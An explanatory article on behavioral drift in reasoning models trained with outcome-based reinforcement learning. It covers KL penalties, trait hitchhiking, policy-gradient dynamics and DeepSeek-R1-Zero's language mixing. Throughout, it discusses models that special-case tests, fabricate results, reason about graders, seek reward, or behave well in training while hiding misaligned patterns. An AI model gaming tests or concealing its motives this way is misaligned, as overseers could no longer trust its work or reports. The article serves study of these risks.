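# Behavioral drift in reasoning models after outcome-based reinforcement learning

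## Outcome-based reinforcement learning and the small-update argument

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers train models to do this mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Some models trained this way did things that the models they started from seldom did. They mixed languages within a sentence, wrote traces that people could hardly follow, produced code that returned the values a test expected without solving the problem, fabricated actions and results, and reasoned about how a grader might score them.

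Behavioral drift is a change in what a model does, or how often it does it, measured against its own earlier state. Researchers agree that drift happens but disagree about how much of it reinforcement learning causes. The small-update argument, a common view, holds that reinforcement learning causes little drift because it moves a model only slightly away from the dispositions it acquired from human text, so those dispositions still predict what it will do. Some optimism about AI safety rests on this argument, since a model that stays close to human text should fail in ways that people recognize.

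### The training sequence

In pretraining, the first stage, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of books, code, articles and forum posts. The resulting base model only continues documents, so it may well follow a bare question with more questions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions one early way to make such a model act as an assistant, which was to put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation.

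Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example responses. It uses the same objective as pretraining, on a much narrower set of texts. Every token of an example contributes to the loss, so the model moves toward the examples' phrasing and tone as well as their content.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model without example responses, using only a check on the result, such as whether a number is correct or a test passes. Safety training usually comes late in a model's training and aims at refusals, honesty and compliance with the developer's policies. It can use example responses or reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second neural network that learns to score responses. When the reward model learns from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

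In practice, developers repeat and interleave these stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models trained from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight into outcome-based reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 first learned to imitate a few thousand traces in a conversational style, then went through reinforcement learning, a second supervised round on reasoning and non-reasoning data, and a second reinforcement learning stage that added reward models for helpfulness and safety. Comparing R1 with its base model therefore shows the combined effect of all four stages.

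### One step on one problem

In DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the current model writes 16 traces, each ending in an answer, for a problem such as 347 × 28. A rule-based checker gives a trace 1 if its answer is 9,716 and 0 otherwise. An equally weighted format reward depends only on whether the working and the answer are inside the right tags.

Suppose all 16 traces follow the format and four reach the right answer. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each trace's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 for each correct trace and −0.58 for each of the other twelve. The optimizer then changes the parameters to make the tokens in the correct traces more probable and those in the others less probable, in proportion to these values. Each training step does this for 32 problems, or 512 traces, and R1-Zero's run lasted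 10,400 steps.

Every token in the four correct traces gets +1.73, including those in dead ends. One trace may have multiplied 347 by 30 and subtracted 694. Another may have made a false start, abandoned it, written a line in Chinese and still reached 9,716. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, says he finds it strange to train on outcomes alone and then believe that the model has learned something about the process.

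Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the objective in a way that makes the omission easy to see. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, is their term for the outcome-based kind.) For a problem x with correct answer y, a trace z and a model π, the expected reward is

R = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ π(y | x) ], where π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

R is the probability that the model gives the right answer, summed over every trace that could lead to it and averaged over problems. Because R sums over traces, two models that write different traces but reach the right answer equally often earn the same reward. The wording of a trace affects the reward only as far as it helps the model reach the right answer, and text can do that without a person being able to follow it.

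If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Kambhampati also points out that the method needs a starting model that already guesses right some of the time. This kind of reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model itself wrote, and the small-update argument is based on this limit.

However, the traces come from the current model, which by step 5,000 has already been changed by 4,999 earlier steps. Text that the base model would almost never write can gradually become likely enough to be sampled.

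### KL divergence and the KL penalty

To call an update small, one needs a unit. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the standard definition for two distributions P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

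The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over texts drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each text is under P than under Q. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The order of P and Q matters, because the average runs over P's texts alone. A distance in nats therefore means little unless its direction is known. If a base model opens its solutions in one of two ways, equally often, and training makes it drop one entirely but changes nothing else, KL(trained ‖ base) is log 2, about 0.69 nats. KL(base ‖ trained) is infinite, because the trained model never writes half of the base model's texts. If training instead adds an opening that the base model never used, KL(trained ‖ base) is the infinite one. Real models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so real values stay finite, but the asymmetry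 remains. Lambert calls the version with the trained model first the reverse KL, and most penalties in reinforcement learning use it. Sullivan and Koller measure language drift in the other direction, with human language first.

A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so that training maximizes

E[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x) is the reward for a text x, π₀ is a reference model (typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning), and β sets the price of moving away from it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out where training ends up with and without the penalty. Without it, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on a handful if several tie, and loses the variety of the original. They call this distribution collapse. With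 it, the best possible model is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of a Bayesian update. The pretrained model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β decides how heavily the evidence counts.

Two reasoning traces that both end in the correct answer earn the same reward, so the formula's exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. If 2% of the reference model's correct traces switch languages, then 2% of the trained model's correct traces should too. Across all traces, the frequency of a given wording would change only if that wording is correlated with correctness.

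Actual training can differ greatly from this ideal case. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps that makes 26 reference models, and only the first can have been the base model, so after that the penalty kept R1-Zero close to its own recent versions. The coefficient is also very small. Taken at face value, the formula with β = 0.001 gives a correct trace a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ over a wrong one, though this is only a rough guide because DeepSeek's algorithm rescales its rewards. In principle, even a penalty this small preserves the relative odds of the correct traces. But the optimizer works from 16 samples per problem and stops well short of the optimum, so chance differences in sampling can become habits of the model, which the next reference model then includes.

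### The argument and its proponents

The small-update argument is roughly that pretraining on human text already teaches a model an enormous range of ways to write, reason and behave, and that reinforcement learning selects from this range because it can work only with what the model samples. Under a KL penalty, this selection has the exact form of updating on evidence, and Lambert reports work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point even without the penalty. On this argument, the trained model is approximately the base model conditioned on behaving like something that gets right answers, so one can predict its behavior by studying the base model.

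Marks and colleagues give the fullest recent version on Anthropic's alignment blog. In their persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is original and cite forerunners back to 2022. Much of their evidence concerns models that generalize from their training in unexpected ways. Researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm humans, but this broader change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The difference makes sense if training shifts the model toward the sort of character that would produce a given response, because sabotaging someone's code unasked is evidence of malice, while writing insecure code on request is evidence of following instructions. Marks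 and colleagues also cite a feature that researchers found inside GPT-4o, which controls this broad misbehavior and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents.

The insecure-code experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning draws on pretrained characters. They bear less directly on reasoning models, because they trained on example responses in which every token was scored. Outcome-based reinforcement learning does not score the reasoning trace, and whether the trace belongs to the character is an open question, as Marks and colleagues note. Their account predicts that the trace stays readable if the model treats it as the Assistant's thinking, but it makes no clear prediction if the trace is just computation on the way to the Assistant's reply.

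A stricter version of their view, "fine-tuning = conditioning", holds that fine-tuning amounts to a Bayesian update over hypotheses about who is writing. They find this somewhat too strong for the evidence. They cite mixed evidence for the looser claim that later training mostly draws out abilities the model already had. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. They expect that massively increasing later training would make models less like their base models, though their impression is that the persona account did not get worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when such training increased greatly. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of the same work, raises the same concern about longer and more intensive training.

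Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, had earlier named the conditioning reading the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that RLHF produces a predictive model that behaves as the pretrained one would under some particular condition. They rely on Korbak and colleagues' result and suspect that cruder limits, such as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance, may work about as well, though they grant that the proof does not cover them. They note that models trained with RLHF tend to fall into a narrow set of responses, which would not happen if the hypothesis held exactly. They add that even if training always amounts to some condition, nobody can be sure which, because a reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. A reader's comment on the post objects that the penalties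 used in practice are far weaker than the theory requires, so the result may resemble an update on a hypothetical dataset in which each training example appeared 50 times.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Alex Turner (2024) criticizes the older case for expecting AI systems to scheme, meaning to feign agreement with their developers while pursuing aims of their own. One popular version holds that training will probably produce a schemer because many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave honestly. Turner, quoting Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always memorize their training data and never generalize, which is false. He also objects to the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. He argues that in the algorithms people use, reward mostly sets how strongly each sampled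 action changes the parameters.

Turner's conclusion is narrower than his memo's title suggests. He thinks it implausible that scaled-up pretraining plus "light RLHF" yields a schemer, and he explicitly excludes setups in which developers purposefully train an AI to be agentic and autonomous. A commenter asked him about such a case: a generally capable system with deep serial reasoning, trained for an extremely long time on rich outcome-based tasks. Turner answered that this "could be a very bad idea", since training for agency might well produce it, though he did not think disaster was the default result. Outcome-based training of reasoning models on long coding tasks has moved considerably closer to the commenter's scenario, so it is a mistake to cite the memo as evidence that these models are safe. If "light RLHF" means RLHF that teaches the model nothing qualitatively new, as one commenter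 defined it, the small-update argument is true of light training by definition.

### Comparisons that could count against it

A behavior counts against the small-update argument only if reinforcement learning made it much more common than in the base model, or gave it a form the base model does not show. Language mixing in a released model is therefore not enough evidence by itself, because the base model may mix languages just as often.

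The most direct way to check whether later training changed a behavior is to sample the base model on the same prompts. Marks and colleagues gave models an unfinished passage in which a person promises one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, ending just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers one of the tasks and avoids the other. In one example, the finished model continued with the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically gave the two results near-even odds. Later training therefore changed the model's behavior outside the Assistant's own lines, which would not obviously follow from a pure character-selection account. The comparison cannot show which stage was responsible, because supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety training all lie between the two models.

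For the same test on reasoning traces, the fair baseline is the base model's correct traces rather than all its traces, because reinforcement learning favors correct ones. Some apparent drift may only reflect this selection.

A series of checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, shows when a behavior appears and whether it grows with more reinforcement. If all the checkpoints come from a single reinforcement learning run, the changes between them can't come from other training stages. But the run's settings can still change midway. R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jump at step 8,200 because DeepSeek raised the maximum trace length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. R1's second reinforcement learning stage also changed midway, since DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps.

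The cleanest design trains two copies of the same model in ways that differ in one factor. Sullivan and Koller compared supervised fine-tuning with outcome-based reinforcement learning from the same starting model, and DeepSeek trained with and without a reward for keeping the trace in the target language. Such experiments can establish a cause, which other comparisons rarely can. They are expensive at full scale, so researchers outside the big companies run them on small models, and a small model trained on school mathematics may not behave like a frontier system. A difference between two runs may also be chance, so one pair is not enough. Sullivan and Koller found that separate reinforcement learning runs from the same model, on the same dataset, each developed their own linguistic quirks.

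Graders can mislead researchers during training and afterwards. A reward model used in training may score the trace as well as the outcome. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, but its safety reward model scored the entire response, including the reasoning, so R1's traces were under direct pressure that R1-Zero's were not. After training, researchers often use another language model to rate how readable or honest the traces are, and that model has its own biases.

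A hosting company can also make a sound model produce gibberish by using the wrong prompt format or compressing the model too much, and a reader of the output cannot easily tell this from drift. Even an ordinary setting such as sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, can have this effect. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in R1's second reinforcement learning stage because higher values led to incoherent text.

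The base model may also have learned from other models' output. According to Science News, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3-Base's web-scraped training data could contain output from other companies' models. Text from reasoning models has accumulated online since then, so a newer base model may have learned to write like them before its own reinforcement learning begins. Its traces would then look much the same before and after that training, which a researcher could read as support for the small-update argument even though reinforcement learning in an earlier model had produced the behavior.

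## How a small statistical distance can hold a large change in behavior

Take a model that special-cases tests, meaning that it writes code which returns the values the tests expect, in one response out of 1,000. Reinforcement learning then raises the rate to one in two and changes nothing else. This is a pure case of reweighting, in which a model does only things its base model already did but does them at different rates. Every special-casing response is now 500 times as likely as before, and every other response is about half as likely. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of these ratios over the trained model's responses, half of which are of each kind:

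KL(trained ‖ base) = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 3.11 − 0.35 = 2.76 nats

Averaged over a 5,000-token response, that is about 0.0006 nats per token. One of the two models cheats half the time, but someone who saw only the per-token figure would reasonably conclude that the models were nearly identical.

The total stays small because the divergence grows with the logarithm of a behavior's rarity. The same 2.76 nats would also be enough to make a one-in-a-billion behavior quite common:

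| Rate in the base model | Rate that 2.76 nats can reach | Nats needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 24% | 6.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 15% | 9.7 |

The divergence for the original example is only 0.69 nats when the base model comes first. It would also be 0.69 if the behavior appeared in one in a billion of the base model's responses, because this version averages over those responses, which hardly ever include the behavior.

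A large statistical distance can also come with no visible change in behavior. Suppose the base model writes a certain string once in a million responses, and training makes it ever rarer. Nobody would notice, but KL(base ‖ trained) grows without limit as the string's probability approaches zero. The growth is extremely slow, since the probability would have to fall to about e^(−1,000,000) for this string to add one nat. In practice, large harmless distances are more likely to come from wording. If a response has 50 places where the base model chooses evenly between two synonyms, and the trained model always picks the same one, KL(trained ‖ base) is 50 · ln 2, or about 35 nats. That is more than 12 times the distance in the cheating example, though few readers would mind the change in style.

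### What a KL penalty charges

Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, Korbak and colleagues' optimal model weights each response's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If special-cased responses earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, this multiplies the odds of special-casing by e^(1/β). The base model's odds are 1 to 999, so the optimal model special-cases half of its responses when β is about 0.145 and more than half when β is smaller.

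At R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the penalty for 2.76 nats is about 0.003 of reward. Since half of the responses change, the shift increases net reward if special-casing raises the success rate of those responses by a little over half a percentage point. DeepSeek's rescaling of rewards changes the true threshold, but the threshold would have to be far higher for the penalty to prevent a behavior that reliably earns reward.

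In the Bayesian reading, strong enough evidence overturns any nonzero prior. So even if reinforcement learning is exactly a way of conditioning the base model, that doesn't limit how far the rate of a behavior can move. Korbak and colleagues also mention that in RLHF experiments, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which their account doesn't yet explain. At that rate, a quarter of the divergence gives half of the reward gain, so much of the gain occurs close to the base model.

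### How fast a rewarded behavior spreads

The formula describes where training ends up. To see how quickly it gets there, it helps to start with an idealized rule called exponential weights, in which every step multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η · r), where η is the step size, and then rescales. If responses with some behavior earn Δ more reward than the rest, the odds of the behavior after t steps are

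odds(t) = odds(0) · exp(η · Δ · t)

and they become even after ln(1/odds(0)) / (η · Δ) steps. The time to dominance therefore rises only with the logarithm of rarity. With η · Δ at 0.1, a behavior that starts at 0.1% reaches 1% after 23 steps, 9% after 46, 50% after 69 and 91% after 92. The odds grow by the same factor at every step, but someone who inspects a few dozen responses at a time would see almost nothing for the first third of this period and then an apparently sudden change.

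After T steps, the model's distribution is the base distribution multiplied by exp(ηT · r) and rescaled to sum to 1. This is Korbak and colleagues' optimum with β = 1/(ηT). Under this rule, training for longer without a penalty has the same effect as training to convergence with a weaker penalty.

Plain policy gradient, which is closer to what developers run, is much slower for rare behaviors. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, derives the update for a simple model that chooses among a few actions. The change in each action's score is proportional to its advantage (how much better it does than the current average) times the probability of sampling it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the same rule for DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization: a behavior present in a fraction p of responses gains weight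 in proportion to p times its mean advantage. For one behavior against its alternative, the logarithm of the odds then grows at a rate proportional to 2Δ · p(1 − p), where exponential weights would give a constant rate. At p = 0.001 this is 500 times slower. With the same constant of 0.1 in both rules, the steps needed to reach 50% are roughly as follows:

| Starting rate | Exponential weights | Plain policy gradient |
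|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 66 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 | 5,100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 138 | 5 million |

Under policy gradient, a rare behavior that starts out ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as long to become common. These step counts are not forecasts for language models. DeepSeek's algorithm gives a lone success among 16 attempts a weight of +3.87, compared with +1.73 for each success when four succeed, which speeds up the growth of rare behaviors that work. A network also uses the same parameters for many problems, so reinforcing a habit on one problem can make it more common on others.

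Sampling sets a harder limit, since training can strengthen only what the model writes. R1-Zero's training run sampled about 5.3 million traces. If its rate stayed constant, a one-in-a-thousand behavior would appear about every second step, and a one-in-a-million behavior about five times in the whole run. A one-in-a-billion behavior would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing at all. The smooth growth in the formulas therefore applies only to behaviors the model already shows often enough to appear in the samples.

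The Beam report tested this kind of calculation on real training. It notes that other companies found most safety-relevant behaviors already in place after supervised fine-tuning. Beam's developers agree that the fine-tuned checkpoint is predictive, but they found that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how often a behavior occurs. They predicted these changes more accurately by combining the behavior's prevalence at that checkpoint with its advantage under the reward. They fitted the learning constant on one run, then reused it to compare predicted and realized gains across 318 post-training runs. This partly supports the small-update argument, because the starting model matters, but the starting model alone is not enough to predict the result.

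### Traits that spread without being rewarded

So far the behavior itself has earned the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that the reward does not target. They derive an exact expression for the change in a trait's average level, T, over one training step:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The score s measures how much of the trait a response shows, and ω is the response's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The first term, selection, is the covariance between s and ω. If a single step raised the rate of special-casing from 0.1% to 50%, ω would be 500 for special-cased responses and about 0.5 for the rest, and the covariance would be 0.499, exactly the rise in the rate. The second term, transmission, accounts for any change in a response's own score after the step. It is zero for traits a reader can judge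 from the text, but it can matter for traits that researchers measure in a network's internal activations. Biologists call the full equation the Price equation and use it to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

The reward does not appear in the equation. A trait rises whenever it is more common in the responses that training makes more likely, even if it did nothing to earn the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. Their first test used a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. A hidden quality determined each action's reward, and a separate trait had no effect on it. During training, the trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative. If no action showed the trait, nothing changed, consistent with the sampling limit.

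For a test on a language model, the researchers trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then gave each trained model questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed the answer. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The sum of the equation's estimates closely matched the measured change.

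Following the suggestions did help these models in training, because a blind guess among four options is right only 25% of the time. The trait was therefore closer to a shortcut than to a hitchhiker, and the table experiment demonstrates hitchhiking more cleanly. The close match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the equation is an accounting identity and computing ω requires the models from both before and after the step. We can use it to attribute a change to selection once the change has happened, but not to forecast the change from the base model.

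*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers want to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. They also think measurement would give people a shared way to test arguments now made mostly in words. They report that they verified the framework empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

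### Equal rewards and early chance

The KL-penalized optimum preserves the relative odds of equally rewarded traces, but plain policy gradient in Geodesic's toy model does not. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, but the one that starts out more likely gets a larger update because updates are also proportional to probability. This makes it even more likely, and Geodesic proves that the ratio of the two probabilities keeps increasing.

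Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 6% in one style and 4% in another. Geodesic's equations imply that by the time the model succeeds in 99% of its attempts, the split between the styles has gone from 60:40 to about 92:8, even though both styles earn the same reward. The KL-penalized optimum would have kept the split at 60:40.

This mechanism favors whichever option is already more common, so it cannot explain how a rare quirk with no advantage becomes frequent, but chance in sampling might. Geodesic simulated 20 runs from a starting point where the two tied actions were equally likely, and the runs ended with different mixtures. The spread was wider with smaller groups of samples and larger steps, because a few chance draws at the start made one action more likely and training then increased the imbalance. Sullivan and Koller found that separate runs from the same model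 each developed their own linguistic quirks, which is consistent with this explanation.

In another version of the toy model, the model can attempt a task faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or use a hack that always works. When both are equally likely at the start, training settles on the hack. When the hack starts out rare, the model learns the faithful solution first, but with enough training it switches to the hack, which earns more reward. With random sampling, even some starting points that looked safe occasionally led to an early hack, which training then reinforced. In this setting, a good starting model delays the hack, and whether the delay is long enough depends on how long the developer trains.

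Geodesic calls these toy models intuition pumps, not proof about language models. The toy models have three actions and one task, and their exact dynamics depend on how they represent probabilities.

### The behavioral selection model and reward-seeking

The same reasoning can apply to how a model thinks as well as to what it does. *Physics of RL* summarizes the behavioral selection model as holding that cognitive patterns, meaning recurring motives or ways of reasoning, increase throughout reinforcement learning if they correlate with high reward. This account treats the patterns as competing variants in a population, each spreading according to the reward that follows from it. It fits Turner's objection that reward mostly sets the strength of updates, because a pattern can spread without the system wanting reward.

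One pattern that could spread this way is reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and acts accordingly. Reward-seeking won't necessarily take over, because a model can learn actions that score well without ever thinking about the score. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training task. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when reward-seeking would take over. The toy model classifies each training attempt as reward-seeking or not and gives each kind its own skill, meaning its chance of success. Skills improve with use, and improvements on one task partly carry over to similar tasks. In the post, a skill's learnability is the speed at which it improves.

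With a single task, reward-seeking can win out over task-specific habits if it works better from the start and they don't catch up too quickly, or if it starts level with them but improves fast enough to pull ahead. With many tasks, it can also benefit from transfer between them. A trick for one kind of coding problem helps mainly with that kind, but considering what the grader will accept could help on every task, so every task would reinforce it. A more diverse training set favors reward-seeking if it has an average advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as the task-specific habits.

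According to the post, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be before it dominates. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the number of tasks needed by about the same factor. If real training behaved like this, a low starting rate would do little to stop reward-seeking reasoning from dominating as developers added new kinds of tasks.

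The toy model's conclusion depends on several assumptions that the author describes as strong and unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve the reward-seeking way of doing it. Nobody had tested the toy model on a language model when the post appeared, though the author proposes experiments that would. A reader objected that the toy model includes no penalty for learning more skills. If reward-seeking only works on top of ordinary skill, training might not favor learning both. The toy model also doesn't show whether a reward-seeker would behave badly, since one that tries to do what a good grader would want might behave well on new tasks.

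Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that are maximally fit in training, and that there is no particular reason to expect it to emerge rather than the others. It also says it's far from certain that any of them will arise. Some training techniques can help well-intentioned motives come close to maximal fitness too.

### Staying close to an imitator

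In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty gives false comfort when the base model only predicts what people would do. Much of that comfort comes from treating the base model as a reasonable stand-in for people. Their concern is with the base model as a reference, and they grant that the penalty is well chosen in one respect, because it is very high for a model that often does what its reference almost never does.

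Part of the problem is that two policies can each have a small KL divergence from a third, yet one can have an infinite KL divergence from the other. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain harmful action, and an imitator trained on that person's record gives the action a probability of 0.1%. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. A reinforced model that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from it and incurs no penalty. But the model's KL divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

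Their main theorem concerns unprecedented situations. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis about how the person acts, a second one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts whatever actions maximize reward. Since the event has never happened, both hypotheses fit the record equally well. The second program is slightly longer because it also has to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good plan. If this adds 100 bits, the second hypothesis still has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the first.

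A reinforced model can exploit that weight by waiting for the event and then maximizing reward, with a total divergence of no more than 100 bits, or about 69 nats. This limit applies however long the model acts, and whether or not the people in the training record would ever have behaved this way.

More data helps very little. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also find that total variation distance, a common alternative to KL divergence, would behave much worse, even with a perfect imitation of the trusted person.

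The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy exists within a modest KL budget, but not that training would find it. The argument also assumes an agent capable of recognizing such strategies, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the failure precisely. They tested part of the argument by applying reinforcement learning to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, with a KL penalty toward its own base version. The base model still gave simple behaviors some probability, and the reinforced model exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic and note that it does not test their premise that policies which nearly maximize reward are simple to describe. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet build a practical version to test.

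### "It was already in the base model"

A common reply to evidence of drift is that the behavior was already in the base model. This is often correct and useful. Reinforcement learning selects among behaviors the model produces, so researchers can sample the starting model heavily to find behaviors that training might amplify. The reply also suggests intervening on exploration. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which behaviors the reward evaluates, so developers could influence the outcome by shaping what a model tries during training, without blocking its access to high rewards.

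A language model gives every string some probability, so almost any behavior can be said to be "in the base model" unless the claim specifies a minimum rate. Even a rate that seems meaningful is easy to miss. Someone who reads 300 responses from a model that special-cases tests 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance of seeing no cases. If training raised the rate to 50%, 300 responses would contain about 150 cases, and a company would have good reason to deploy only the original model.

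A model can also take familiar actions for a new motive. *Shaping the exploration* points out that a nice model and a deceptively nice one may do exactly the same things in training, so the reward does almost nothing to favor one over the other. In a third toy model from Geodesic, aligned and misaligned patterns of thought produce the same behavior on the training tasks but different behavior elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two patterns looked the same throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well on new tasks. The starting model determined the outcome, as the small-update argument predicts, but no one could have predicted that outcome from the model's behavior in training.

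*Shaping the exploration* also warns that a model's character can drift far from its pretrained range when reinforcement learning uses at least as much computing power as pretraining. It calls the evidence for its broader case suggestive rather than decisive.

The reply is weakest when many small changes accumulate. Suppose a base model has 20 independent writing habits, each of which appears in 1% of its traces. The chance that all 20 appear in one trace is 10⁻⁴⁰, so no training run would sample such a trace. But each habit would appear in about five of the 512 traces in every step, and if each one helped a little, training could make each one more common separately. Once every habit reached 90%, about 12% of the model's traces would contain all 20. The total distance would be about 76 nats, or 0.015 nats per token over 5,000 tokens.

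Even a KL penalty might not register this accumulation if its reference moves during training, as R1-Zero's did.

The example assumes that the habits are independent and that each one helps, which is a favorable case because real habits may interfere with each other. It still shows that reweighting, repeated often enough, can produce text that is new in practice. Anyone sampling the base model would have found each of the 20 habits within a few hundred traces, but would never have seen all 20 in one trace.

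## Mixed languages and illegible reasoning in open-weight models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the natural place to start looking for drift because it differs from DeepSeek-V3-Base by only one run of outcome-based reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released the weights of both models, so anyone with enough hardware can compare them.

### What DeepSeek reported about R1-Zero

DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because, as it explains in *DeepSeek-R1*, it expected human patterns of reasoning to limit what the model would try. The reward covered only correctness and format, and neither it nor the prompt specified a language or style. The training run took 10,400 steps, or about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, and raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

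DeepSeek names two side effects, poor readability and language mixing. In the current version of the paper, it writes that R1-Zero "occasionally" combined English and Chinese in one trace. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, quotes a stronger description of R1-Zero's content as "often not suitable for reading". The two statements are compatible, since a trace in a single language can also be hard to read. DeepSeek gave no rate for either problem and no V3-Base figures for comparison.

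DeepSeek counted words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", using a list drawn up by three people. The count rose five- to sevenfold over the reinforcement learning run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. This is behavioral drift within a single run, though it is a harmless kind that anyone can read. Traces also grew longer during the run, especially once DeepSeek raised the length limit, so part of the rise may reflect longer text.

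The best measurement of language mixing comes from a much smaller model. DeepSeek took a seven-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate reasoning traces and ran reinforcement learning on it with and without an extra reward for language consistency. Consistency was the proportion of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. It gradually fell during training without the extra reward and held steady with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

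The two runs differed only in that reward, and the decline happened during reinforcement learning, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that outcome-based training can increase mixing. It is only one pair of runs on a small model, though, and it doesn't show why mixing increased. The slight loss on coding may mean that mixed traces were correct slightly more often, in which case training would favor them, but chance in sampling could also have increased mixing.

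### Drift or code-switching?

DeepSeek attributes the mixing to V3-Base having learned mostly from Chinese and English text. The reinforcement learning problems were also all in Chinese or English. On this account, the model mixed the two languages because nothing discouraged it, much as people who share two languages code-switch in conversation.

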